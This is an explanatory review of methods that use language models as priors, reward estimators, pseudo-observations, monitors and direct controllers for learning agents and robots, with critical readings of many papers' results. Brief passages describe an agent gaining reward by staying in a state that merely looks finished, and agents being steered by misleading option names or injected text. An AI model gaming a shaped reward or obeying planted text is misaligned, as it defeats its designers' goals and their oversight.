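The procedure may also count the prior twice, because it samples candidates from the prior and then weights them by the prior again. This happens if repeated samples count separately. In the phone example, it would lower the bin's probability at α = 1 from 0.28 to 0.03.

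### LaGO: guidance without words

In *LaGO*, Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) give Llama-2-7B the task description as text. Small trained networks turn the states and past actions into vectors that the language model can process alongside the text, so movements don't have to be described in words. Another trained network turns the language model's hidden state into a distribution over actions. These networks learn from expert demonstrations.

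The prior then stays fixed while a much smaller policy, with about 57,000 parameters, learns by trial and error. It minimises

L = L_PG + β L_prior

where L_PG is the usual loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and β sets the strength of the guidance. For discrete actions, L_prior is −log π(a_K | s), where a_K is the action the prior predicts. The policy can still choose any other action if the reward justifies it. But β stays constant, so the pull towards the prior remains even after the policy has learned better, and the researchers suggest reducing it over time.

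LaGO was tested on CLEVR-Robot, where the agent rearranges five balls using 40 possible movements, and on Meta-World. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | CLEVR-Robot: PPO | CLEVR-Robot: LaGO | Meta-World: PPO | Meta-World: LaGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the demonstrations | 23.0 | 41.3 | 2.3 | 23.3 |
| The same, reworded | 23.0 | 38.8 | 2.3 | 23.5 |
| New, easier | 13.8 | 14.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
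| New, harder | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Average | 15.1 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 15.2 |

Most of the gain was on tasks the demonstrations covered. PPO had no access to those demonstrations, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the language model's pretraining. A fairer baseline would guide PPO with a network trained on the same demonstrations but without language pretraining. The reported spreads also measure variation over the last ten points of training rather than between separate runs, so they do not show how much the results depend on chance.

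On Meta-World, running the prior directly did better than PPO or LaGO. The small policy takes much less compute to run, but it did not learn to match the model that guided it. A prior built on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) gave worse results than the Llama-2 version, and the policy it guided sometimes did worse than plain PPO. This suggests that the quality of the language model matters, although the two models differ in size as well as in knowledge.

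### Reward-Zero: guessing progress instead of actions

A pretrained model can also estimate how close the agent is to finishing. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, turn this estimate into extra reward. In the basic version, a vision-language model writes a caption for the camera image, and the score is the similarity between the text embeddings of the caption and of a goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The version they used in training skips the caption and compares the image with the goal directly, using CLIP:

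Φ(s) = 0.7 cos(image, goal text) − 0.3 cos(image, first image)

The second part raises the score as the scene becomes less like the starting scene.

To test the score, the researchers took images at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful episodes, which gave 18 steps from one completion level to the next. The CLIP score rose on 13 of them and the best caption-based scores on 12, while a random score would rise on about nine. CLIP had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 5 milliseconds per image compared with 2 seconds for the caption-based scores. CLIP did worst when the relevant objects were small, such as a peg that filled about seven pixels.

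The CLIP score also rose between the first and last image in all six episodes. But the second part of the formula could cause this rise without any language, since the last image always differs from the first. The study does not include a test with the wrong goal sentence, which would show whether the text matters.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues added the score to PPO's existing hand-written reward during training. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often over two million steps than with PPO alone. They published a comparison with PPO only for this task and did not report the number of training runs. Because they added the score to a detailed reward, the comparison does not show whether the score could replace one.

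Adding a wrong reward can change which behaviour the agent learns to value. A soft action prior avoids this risk if it leaves every action some probability, because learned values can eventually outweigh a bad guess. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step is also safe, because the discounted additions cancel over a long episode, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change. But Reward-Zero also adds a bonus that depends on the score itself, so an agent may gain by staying in a state that merely looks finished.

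## What happens when the model's knowledge is wrong

Experience can eventually outweigh a soft action prior that is wrong, but the agent loses reward until it does. Researchers can measure this loss most cleanly in a bandit problem, where the agent picks one of several options in each round and sees only that option's reward. The agent does not have to move, and its choices do not affect the rewards available later, so clumsy movement or poor planning cannot explain a bad result, as they could with a robot.

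The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent lost by not choosing the best option from the start. If r_t is the expected reward of the agent's choice in round t, and r*_t is that of the best option, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a reader's history, and the best option can change from round to round. Several experiments below use LinUCB, a standard algorithm that predicts each option's reward from the context with a linear formula. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as data on an option accumulate, which leads the agent to try options it has little data on.

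Wrong starting data can greatly slow an agent's learning. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a case with two options, where data collected in advance favour the worse one. An algorithm that treats these data as real avoids the better option for on the order of e^(1/Δ) rounds, where Δ is the difference between the options' average rewards. When Δ is 0.1, e^(1/Δ) is about 22,000. An algorithm that ignored the data would find the better option far sooner.

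### Predicted rewards as data

In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict, after each round, the rewards of the options the agent did not pick. The bandit algorithm LinUCB adds each prediction to its data as a pseudo-observation with a weight below 1, while a real reward has a weight of 1.

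The effect of a systematic error is easiest to see without any context. Suppose an option has n real rewards that average μ, and m predictions that average μ + b. The weighted average is

(nμ + mw(μ + b)) / (n + mw) = μ + mwb / (n + mw)

The last term is the bias. Pershin and colleagues give the same expression for LinUCB, up to a constant factor. The table shows the size of the bias when the predictions are too high by b = 0.5 and have a weight of w = 0.1.

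| Real rewards (n) | Predictions (m) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.02 |

If the five options are picked equally often, each has 20 real rewards and 80 predictions after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, each has ten times as many of both, so the bias is unchanged. More experience removes the bias only if the predictions stop or count for less over time. If they stop after the first 100 rounds, the bias falls to 0.02.

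Wrong predictions do more harm when the agent picks some options much less often than others. An agent rarely picks an option that the language model underrates, so that option gets few real rewards and many predictions. With 5 real rewards and 95 predictions that are too low by 0.5, the estimate is too low by 0.33. The predictions also shrink the uncertainty bonus, so the agent has less reason to try the option again.

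In return, the predictions reduce the effect of chance. Suppose that rewards and predictions both have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 real rewards, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11, and adding 80 predictions lowers it to 0.08. Judged by mean squared error, the predictions improve the estimate if their bias is below about 0.27. With 200 real rewards and 800 predictions, that limit falls to about 0.08, so predictions with a bias of 0.15 would by then make the estimate worse, although they improved it at first.

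This is the case for decay, which means reducing w over time. If w starts at 0.1 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/100), the predictions over 1,000 rounds have about the same total weight as 80 predictions at full weight, and the bias again ends up near 0.02. Pershin and colleagues also propose calibration gating, which sets the weight according to how accurate the language model has been:

w_t = λ exp(−η E_t)

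Here λ is the maximum weight, η sets how strict the gate is, and E_t is a running average of the model's squared errors. To measure these errors, the system has the language model predict the chosen option's reward before revealing it.

LOLA, an earlier method that Pershin and colleagues describe, treats the language model's prediction for each option as a fixed number of pseudo-observations, which real data eventually outnumber. It computes each option's score with and without the predictions and uses the lower of the two. The predictions therefore can't raise an option's score above what the real data alone would give, but they can still lower it when the language model underrates the option.

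### News articles and mushrooms

Pershin and colleagues tested their method on two problems, using GPT-4o-mini for the predictions. In the first, the agent recommends one of five news articles to a reader and earns 1 if the reader clicks on it. In the second, the agent decides whether to eat a mushroom. It earns 5 for eating an edible mushroom or refusing a poisonous one, loses 35 for eating a poisonous one, and earns nothing for refusing an edible one. The table shows regret after 100 rounds.

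| Source of predictions | News | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 265 |
| Generic question | 35 | 295 |
| Generic question, with mushroom features in the history | – | 365 |
| Task-specific question | 26 | – |
| Task-specific question, with gating | 33 | – |

The generic question was what reward each unplayed option would have produced. The task-specific one was how likely this reader was to click on each article. Pershin and colleagues report that the generic question led to hedged predictions of 0.2 to 0.5. Readers clicked on only about 8% of the candidate articles, so these predictions were much too high.

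The drop in regret from 32 to 26 is limited evidence that the task-specific predictions help. Only about 38% of rounds included an article that the reader had clicked on, so picking at random would give a regret of about 30. LinUCB alone, at 32, had therefore learned nothing useful in 100 rounds. Adding the predictions raised the number of clicks from roughly 6 to 12 in a single run.

Gating removed this gain. Pershin and colleagues say the gate was too strict and reduced the weight to below 0.02, but this doesn't fit their own formula. They set λ to 0.3 and η to 10, and report that the error E_t settled between 0.05 and 0.08. These values give a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, which is higher than the constant 0.1 in the ungated version. Either the reported errors are wrong or the gate increased the language model's influence.

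Squared error is also a poor measure of a model's usefulness when most rewards are 0. A model that always predicted no click would have an average squared error of about 0.08 on a randomly chosen article. That is no worse than the upper end of the range Pershin and colleagues measured, so their gate could hardly separate useful models from useless ones.

In the mushroom task, GPT-4o-mini's predictions for the same option switched between −35 and +5 from round to round. But eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 to the regret, so the increase from 265 to 295 is equivalent to less than one extra mistake, and the increase from 265 to 365 to two or three. Pershin and colleagues did not try gating or a task-specific question here, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have helped.

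The paper concludes that the wording of the question matters more than the decay schedule. Its results are consistent with this, but it compares only a constant weight and one gated version, and tests none of the schedules that reduce the weight over time.

### Starting from simulated people

Another approach uses the language model only before the agent starts. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) trains the bandit on choices simulated by a language model before it sees real ones. Real choices then gradually outnumber the simulated ones. *LLM-PriorCB* follows the same principle but has the language model estimate rewards, which become a separate prior for each option.

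The early rounds matter most in services where new options keep arriving. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of online comments, many of which have little or no feedback when the system must decide whether to show them.

Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested how wrong the simulated choices can be before they do harm. They used surveys in which Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines, immigrants or holiday destinations. A language model simulated each person's choices from their characteristics, and the researchers then reversed a share of its answers. The table shows how much GPT-4o's simulated choices reduced regret in the vaccine survey, compared with starting without them. Negative numbers mean regret rose.

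| Answers reversed | 1,000 simulated choices (%) | 10,000 simulated choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −7.8 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −32.4 |

More simulated data made good answers slightly more useful and bad answers far more harmful. At 50%, the choices contain no information but still raised regret, because LinUCB counts them as evidence. Its uncertainty bonus then shrinks, and it explores too little.

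Replacing answers with random ones, instead of reversing them, did no clear harm, even when 70% of the answers were replaced. Bayley and colleagues take this to mean that bandits tolerate random errors better than systematic ones. However, a random answer to a two-way question matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers reverses only 35% of them, and deliberately reversing 35% did no harm either.

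When no errors were added, the results depended mainly on the survey's subject. In the vaccine survey, all four language models reduced regret by at least 7% when they supplied 10,000 choices. In the immigration survey, none had an effect clearly different from zero. In the travel survey, Qwen 3's choices raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5%, depending on the number of choices, though the margin of error for the largest set includes zero. A real model's own errors can therefore do harm, but the harm measured here was small.

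Bayley and colleagues also calculated how far the preferences implied by the simulated choices were from those of the real respondents. Within each survey, ranking the four models by this distance gave exactly the same order as ranking them by their effect on regret. A new system can't use the distance as a warning sign, however, because calculating it requires real choices that the system lacks. A check may also become outdated when the model is updated. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave larger improvements than the version available about nine months later.

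### How much weight a prior deserves

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) estimated how many people a survey would need to produce a prior as good as a language model's. The method asks Qwen3-32B about a user's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. It converts the answers into a prior, a probability distribution over the user's preferences, and updates it as the user makes choices. The researchers compared this prior with others fitted to surveys of increasing size.

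Across seven datasets, before seeing any of a user's choices, the language model's prior predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the model's prior was as useful as data from about 6 to 40 surveyed users, but measured by accuracy it was as useful as data from at most about six on all but one dataset. On three datasets, a single real choice from the user closed the accuracy gap between the two priors.

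The model's stated uncertainty was a bigger problem than its guesses. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked it for a plausible range for each answer. On the one dataset where they tested these ranges, they had to widen them about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with a fixed, broad prior. A prior's weight is proportional to the inverse square of its standard deviation, so a range 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times too much weight. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers also made the prior much too narrow.

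Even with the fixed spread, the prior could be overconfident. For Chinese car buyers, its estimates were roughly right in direction but wrong in size. It predicted 44% of choices correctly, compared with 36% for the uninformed prior, but its log-loss was worse.

In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) varied the weight an agent gave to its prior. The agent sends each of 1,824 questions to one of three language models and learns which model gives the best answers. Its priors came from recorded scores, not from a language model's guesses, so the experiment shows the effect of a wrong prior, whatever its source. To create a badly wrong prior, Taberner-Miller swapped the scores of the cheapest and most expensive models, so that the worst model appeared to be the best. The table shows the median regret over 20 runs, which was 78.2 with no prior.

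| Prior | Worth 10 observations | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Inverted | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

A prior weighted as 10 observations provided more than half of the largest benefit when it was correct and did no harm at the median when it was inverted. When the weight was raised to 1,000 observations, the inverted prior did more harm than the correct one did good. Incomplete priors still helped. One based only on mathematics questions, on which the three models perform similarly, lowered median regret to between 60.9 and 66.7.

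The agent gradually forgets old data, which limits the damage from a wrong prior. After 1,000 questions, a prior keeps only about 5% of its original weight. Taberner-Miller tuned the agent without a prior separately from the others, and it explores more than they do. Some of the apparent benefit of a weak prior may therefore come from exploring less.

### When the language model makes the choice

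In all of these systems, a separate learner combines the language model's guesses with real rewards, and its designer decides how much weight the guesses get. The designer loses that control when the language model chooses the actions itself. Austin and colleagues tested such agents on a bandit with three options that had fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The agent saw the average reward of each option it had tried. In the helpful condition, the options were correctly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading condition, the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest".

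The table shows regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard algorithm that does not use names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

When the options had random names, Qwen explored about as well as UCB1. With misleading names, it mostly stayed with an option that gave a third of the highest available reward, although trying each option once would have revealed the best one. When Austin and colleagues framed the same problem as a clothing recommendation task, OLMo chose the worst option every time.

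A model that receives a reward of 25 can't tell from that number that another option gives 75. The models explored much more when the researchers made all the rewards negative, even though the differences between options stayed the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models judge rewards against an expected scale learned in pretraining, on which a positive number looks good enough.

Gemini was much more resistant to misleading names, but they could still increase its regret. In the clothing task, when the names required some knowledge of the user and the climate, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Adding a warning that names might mislead usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they weren't, though the size of the change varied widely. Each condition had only ten runs, enough to establish the largest differences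 but not the small ones.

Anyone who can add text to what an agent's language model reads may also be able to manipulate the agent's choices.

### Hints for a driving policy

A wrong guess that merely lowers the reward in a bandit problem can cause a collision in a vehicle. Chen, Leng and colleagues (2025) report in *HCRMP* that Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers were free of hallucinations only 57.95% of the time on tasks that tested its understanding of driving scenes and its choice of response. That model is now several generations old, and the figure comes from a general test rather than from the advice used in their own system.

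Their remedy is to treat the language model's output as a hint. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the steering, throttle and brakes, and the language model influences it in two ways:

1. It classifies the road situation and the positions of important road users. The system encodes the result as 13 numbers and adds them to the policy's observations.
2. It sets weights for different aspects of driving, such as safety, comfort and efficiency. Each aspect has its own critic, and training favours actions for which the weighted total of the critics' estimates is high. To make the weights more reliable, the system first retrieves relevant passages from traffic regulations and technical standards.

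The 13 numbers are only a hint, so if they are often wrong in training, the policy can learn to rely on its cameras instead. But it cannot learn to ignore the weights, because they determine what counts as good driving. If the language model gives efficiency too much weight near a hidden pedestrian, the policy learns to drive too fast there, and nothing else in its training objective corrects this.

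In simulation, the system succeeded in 87% of episodes when overtaking in heavy traffic, compared with 62% for the same kind of reinforcement learning without a language model. In a hazardous scenario with moderate traffic, it collided in 31% of episodes, compared with 60% for a version without the 13 numbers and 52% for a version without the retrieved regulations.

These results suggest that the hints were useful on average, but they do not show that the policy can withstand false ones. Chen, Leng and colleagues did not give the policy deliberately wrong hints or measure how many hints were wrong. A policy learns how much to rely on its hints from the errors it encounters in training. If a hint was reliable in training but fails in a new town, the policy has had no reason to learn to rely on it less.

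### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average can hide errors that mostly affect one group of people. Bayley and colleagues warn that a language model's simulated choices may show demographic or ideological bias, which a recommendation system would act on from its first day. They did not measure this bias, so their warning is based on what is known about language models in general.

The bandit calculations show why this kind of bias could last. If the prior is too low for options that suit a small group, the agent seldom offers them and so collects little evidence to correct the mistake. Overall regret might still fall, because the prior is accurate for everyone else.

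A prior can also lower regret because it is biased. In the immigration survey, respondents chose which of two applicants to admit, based on details such as education, profession and country of origin. The bandit earned a reward for picking the same applicant as the respondent. If respondents were prejudiced against some countries, a prior with the same prejudice would lower regret and look well aligned. Bayley and colleagues therefore recommend checking priors for fairness separately. One possible check is to change only an applicant's country of origin and see whether the language model's choice changes.

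## Correcting the context while the agent runs

The context an agent receives at the start of an episode can prove wrong before the episode ends. A speech recogniser may transcribe "the milk" as "the cream cheese", or the user may say "the milk, not the butter" when the arm is already moving. Sometimes the instruction is right but the robot drifts. For example, a badly calibrated joint may pull the hand slightly to the left on every movement, and the instruction "pick up the orange juice" doesn't include the push to the right needed to correct it.

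A two-speed design can send new context during an episode, but this helps only if the policy can act on it.

### Why a new instruction often fails halfway through a task

In tests reported in *DeRail* (2026), researchers changed the instruction partway through an episode. On tasks from LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90% of episodes when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34% when it came after 25. On another benchmark, CALVIN, success fell below 1% for the latest changes. The researchers discarded any movements the policy had already planned, so leftover plans do not explain these failures. A policy trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching for the nearest object when it received that instruction mid-task.

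The likely cause is a kind of scene shortcut. In demonstrations, a gripper just above a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so a policy can predict the next movement from the gripper's position without using the instruction. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much swapping the instruction changed the planned movement. As the gripper approached an object, the effect shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred in all three policies tested, although the new instruction still changed their internal text features.

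Both papers propose remedies that need no retraining. DeRail's method asks the policy for its movement under the new instruction, a_new, and under an interfering one, a_old. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_new + (λ/d)(a_new − a_old)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and d is the gripper's distance from recorded paths for the interfering task. For changes at steps 15 to 21 on CALVIN, the correction raised π0.5's success from 6% to 55%. It can do little in states where the two movements are nearly identical, as the researchers also observed. Causeway adjusts the policy's internal features to return the arm to a pose from which the policy can start the new task. It raised average success across the three policies from 3–26% to 47–65%. Both methods rely on recorded demonstrations of the tasks.

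### RoboThink: undoing before redoing

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler way to bring the robot back, using only the robot's own command history. A large vision-language model monitors the robot while a faster policy controls it. The policy plans movements in short chunks. After each of the first three chunks, and then after every fourth chunk, the monitor receives the user's request, recent images, and a table comparing the commanded movements with the actual ones. It reports whether the robot is doing the right task and whether its movements are drifting.

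If the goal is wrong, the monitor writes a new instruction. Before following it, the robot replays its past commands in reverse order and with opposite signs, keeping the gripper open. This "undo before redo" returns the arm to a state the policy has learned to start from.

The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO for two policies, Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy. In the "changed" rows, the policy alone received the correct instruction after three chunks but did not undo its movements.

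| Request | Fast-WAM alone | With RoboThink | Cosmos Policy alone | With RoboThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 51 | 73 | 76 | 90 |
| Misheard as another task | 0 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
| Misheard as another object | 53 | 98 | 44 | 98 |
| Changed to another task | 7 | 91 | 20 | 100 |
| Changed to another object | 71 | 100 | 47 | 100 |

Policies told to fetch the wrong object still brought the right one about half the time, probably by accident. These scenes come from LIBERO-Object, and the object the user wanted was the scene's usual target, so a policy following the scene shortcut would fetch it regardless of the instruction.

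The language model contributed little to the gains on changed requests. The experiment supplied the correct instruction and triggered the undoing automatically, so the improvement shows the value of retracing the movement. Misheard requests do require the monitor to detect a mismatch, but the monitor always had the user's true request, and only the policy had the wrong one. If the monitor had also received the wrong request, nothing in the system would have caught the error.

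Success depends on when the robot retraces its steps. When it did so only after the monitor reported that it was off task, Fast-WAM completed 56% of misheard tasks instead of 96%. When it did so at every rewrite, including those that only clarified the user's wording, success on reworded requests fell from 73% to 68% without drift and from 81% to 59% under a constant drift.

Needless undoing does more harm under drift, probably because the drift does not reverse with the commands. If a drift δ adds to every command, n steps forward move the hand by Σa + nδ and the n reversed steps move it by −Σa + nδ, so it ends up 2nδ from its starting point. The tests of misheard and changed requests involved no drift, so they did not expose this problem. Reversing the arm's movements also cannot undo some effects, such as a spilled drink.

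### Teaching the policy to read feedback

Correcting for drift requires a different kind of context, such as "push right, slightly", which no policy trained on task instructions has learned to follow. Adding such feedback to Fast-WAM's ordinary prompt lowered its success under a random drift from 42% to 16%. The policy reacted to the extra text but not to its meaning, since feedback with the opposite advice moved the arm in the same way. Even without drift, a 38-word note with no useful content cut success from 96% to 51%.

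RoboThink therefore gives feedback its own input and trains the policy to use it:

1. The robot attempts training tasks under various drifts. The monitor estimates the drift, δ̂, and the system subtracts it from the policy's planned movement a to get a corrected one, a′ = a − δ̂. The policy learns to produce a′ when it receives the matching feedback. Training never uses the true drift.
2. Only the part of the network that produces actions reads the feedback, with trained markers separating it from the instruction. Fast-WAM's larger part, which processes the scene as if to predict what happens next, receives only the instruction.
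3. In half of the training examples, the system substitutes feedback about some other drift and changes the target movement to match. This is counterfactual feedback.

Suppose the policy plans a leftward command of 0.3. If the feedback describes a leftward drift of 0.1, the target is 0.2. If it describes a rightward drift of 0.1, the target is 0.4. With no feedback, the target stays at 0.3. The state is identical in all three cases, so the policy can produce the right target only by using the feedback. Because counterfactual feedback can't be predicted from the scene, the earlier information bound leaves room for the text to add information.

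It also raised success more than any other ingredient. In versions trained on an eighth of the data, success rose from 47% to 82% under a constant drift and from 56% to 80% under a random one. The feedback also had to be restricted to the action-producing part. When both parts read it, before the markers and counterfactual feedback were added, success was 2% under the constant drift and 42% under the random one, no better than without a monitor.

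### Results under drift

The tests used nine LIBERO tasks excluded from the feedback training, with five starting positions each. The constant drift added 0.1 to every component of every command, and the random drift used a different random offset for each episode. Because the base policy had already been trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task, the results show that it can apply feedback to other tasks from that training, but not that it can perform unseen tasks.

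| System | Constant drift (%) | Random drift (%) | Median time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 9 | 42 | 11 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 53 | 58 | 2.3 min |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 78 | 84 | 2.1 min |
| RoboThink, with Claude Opus 5.5 as monitor | 87 | 84 | 55 s |
| Policy, with the monitor's estimate subtracted | 84 | 93 | – |

RoboThink led GPT-6 Astra by only four of 45 episodes under the constant drift and had no lead under the random drift. Its savings are much clearer. It used about 8,000 input tokens per episode, compared with 1.2 million for GPT-6 Astra. RoboThink spent most of its 55 seconds on calls to the monitor, which took about 8 seconds each while the robot stood still.

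In the last row of the table, subtracting the monitor's estimate directly from the untrained policy's commands worked about as well as the trained feedback input, which complicates the case for training one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues call the subtraction rule privileged because it requires knowing the form of the fault and what each number in a command does. But their training procedure uses the same subtraction to create its targets, so it requires the same knowledge. A trained input should be more useful for faults that no simple formula can correct, but the evidence for this is weak. When a downward force acted on the hand as it held an object, RoboThink succeeded 59% of the time and the subtraction rule 56%.

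Estimating a steady drift may not require much knowledge from pretraining either. A text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, still raised success to 78% and 76% using the table of movements. A short program that averaged the differences between commanded and actual movements might work just as well, but the experiments did not include one.

The measurements in that table may be essential. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned a person's one-sentence correction into a small adjustment to a policy's movements, which rescued 65 of 139 failed episodes on familiar tasks. A vision-language model that watched the same failures and wrote the same kind of correction rescued none in up to ten attempts.

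### What wrong feedback does

A policy that has learned to follow feedback will also follow wrong feedback. If the true drift is δ and the estimate is δ̂, the robot still drifts by δ − δ̂ after the correction. An estimate of the right size but in the wrong direction doubles the error, and a false alarm creates a drift where there was none. RoboThink's policy reversed its correction when researchers gave it the opposite feedback. This is evidence that the policy uses the text, but it also means that the policy cannot protect against a bad monitor's errors.

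Across ten monitors, success under drift correlated strongly with the accuracy of their estimates (r = 0.96), and all ten improved on the policy alone. Without drift, RoboThink succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the policy alone, a loss the paper attributes to false alarms. There was no such loss on RoboTwin 2.0.

Calling the monitor only after a failed attempt avoids most false alarms. With a second try from the same starting position, success was 84% under both drifts and 97% without drift. This approach requires detecting the failure and resetting the scene, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible after a robot has broken a glass.

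A monitor also cannot give an agent a skill it lacks. When objects moved or obstacles appeared during an episode, RoboThink raised the success rate under random drift from 4% to only 20%. All of its experiments were in simulation.

### Letting the language model control the robot

A language model can control the robot arm directly instead of passing its conclusions to a policy. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every target position on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo. It succeeded in 22.5% of episodes, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same controls. Astra did well on tasks that depended on understanding language but poorly on those that required precise movement. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of episodes, compared with 79% for the best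 trained policy.

The model's success depends considerably on the controls it is given. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, had the same model control the robot with simple commands, such as moving the gripper a set distance along one axis. Its success rate on RoboDojo was 35.7%, rising to 47.2% when the prompt included one demonstration written in those commands. A single demonstration had not helped in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, which presented demonstrations as poses or descriptions. Control is still slow. In a timing test with another language model, each round took 9.7 seconds of computation for 2.1 seconds of movement.

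*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real robot arms, using six tasks with a limit of 40 actions. The best average scores were 45% to 48%, mostly for partial progress. When a stronger model scored badly, it had usually made a mistake it could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table. Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, so the case for keeping a separate policy may weaken quickly. Safety is also an obstacle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped their tests on real arms after Astra's commands damaged the equipment.

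### MIRA: screening advice during learning

RoboThink corrects a policy already trained on its tasks, whereas in *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) a language model suggests subgoals and action sequences to an agent still learning by trial and error. The agent stores these suggestions in a memory, along with its own best attempts. It queries the model again only when the memory has provided no useful guidance for several episodes.

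MIRA screens each new suggestion by the language model's confidence. If the model's word probabilities are available, the system averages them. Otherwise, it sends the model the same question several times and keeps only answers on which most samples agree. This check measures only the model's confidence or consistency, unlike the previous section's gating method, which measured a model's errors against real rewards.

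Accepted advice then influences learning through

Ã = ηA + ξU

where A, the advantage, estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and U measures how well the action matches useful entries in the memory. Over time η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. Suppose the memory favours an action (U = 0.4) that the agent's own estimates count against (A = −0.1). With η = 0.8 and ξ = 0.4, the total is +0.08 and learning encourages the action. Later, with η = 1 and ξ = 0.05, the total is −0.08 and learning discourages it.

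In a grid world with a locked door and distracting objects, MIRA needed about 30 queries per run, while a method that uses the language model as a constant teacher needed more than 500 to reach a similar final return.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong also switched off the screening late in training and replaced the language model with one that gave worse advice. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. This was a mild test, because the advice had little weight by then. A more revealing test used different models from the start. Gemma 3 advised checking the door after picking up any object, and the agent learned to waste steps. Screening for confidence cannot remove a mistake that a model makes consistently. All the experiments used grid worlds.

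### Robots that ask for help

When an instruction is ambiguous, the person who gave it can settle the matter. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, should ask which one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when to do so:

1. A language model lists four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability.
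2. Beforehand, people label the correct option in several hundred example scenarios. The score for each example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option.
3. The system sorts these scores and picks a cut-off. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the basic version uses the 341st smallest score, q.
4. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks.

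This procedure is called conformal prediction. If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of 401 ranks, so the correct option stays in the set with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the agent asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, the agent would have needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

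The questions can become a burden. When a real robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, close to its 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Labelling 400 examples for multi-step tasks took about four hours.

Later methods are designed to ask fewer or better questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the language model first reason about its own uncertainty. They report fewer unnecessary questions with the same kind of guarantee.

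KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system samples ten movement plans from the policy, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several options remain after calibration, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over and later learns from the correction.

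On two real-robot tasks, people had to intervene in about 5% to 6% of steps, compared with 6% to 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% to 26% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request for help. Clarifying questions raised success by 15 percentage points, but each condition had only 20 trials.

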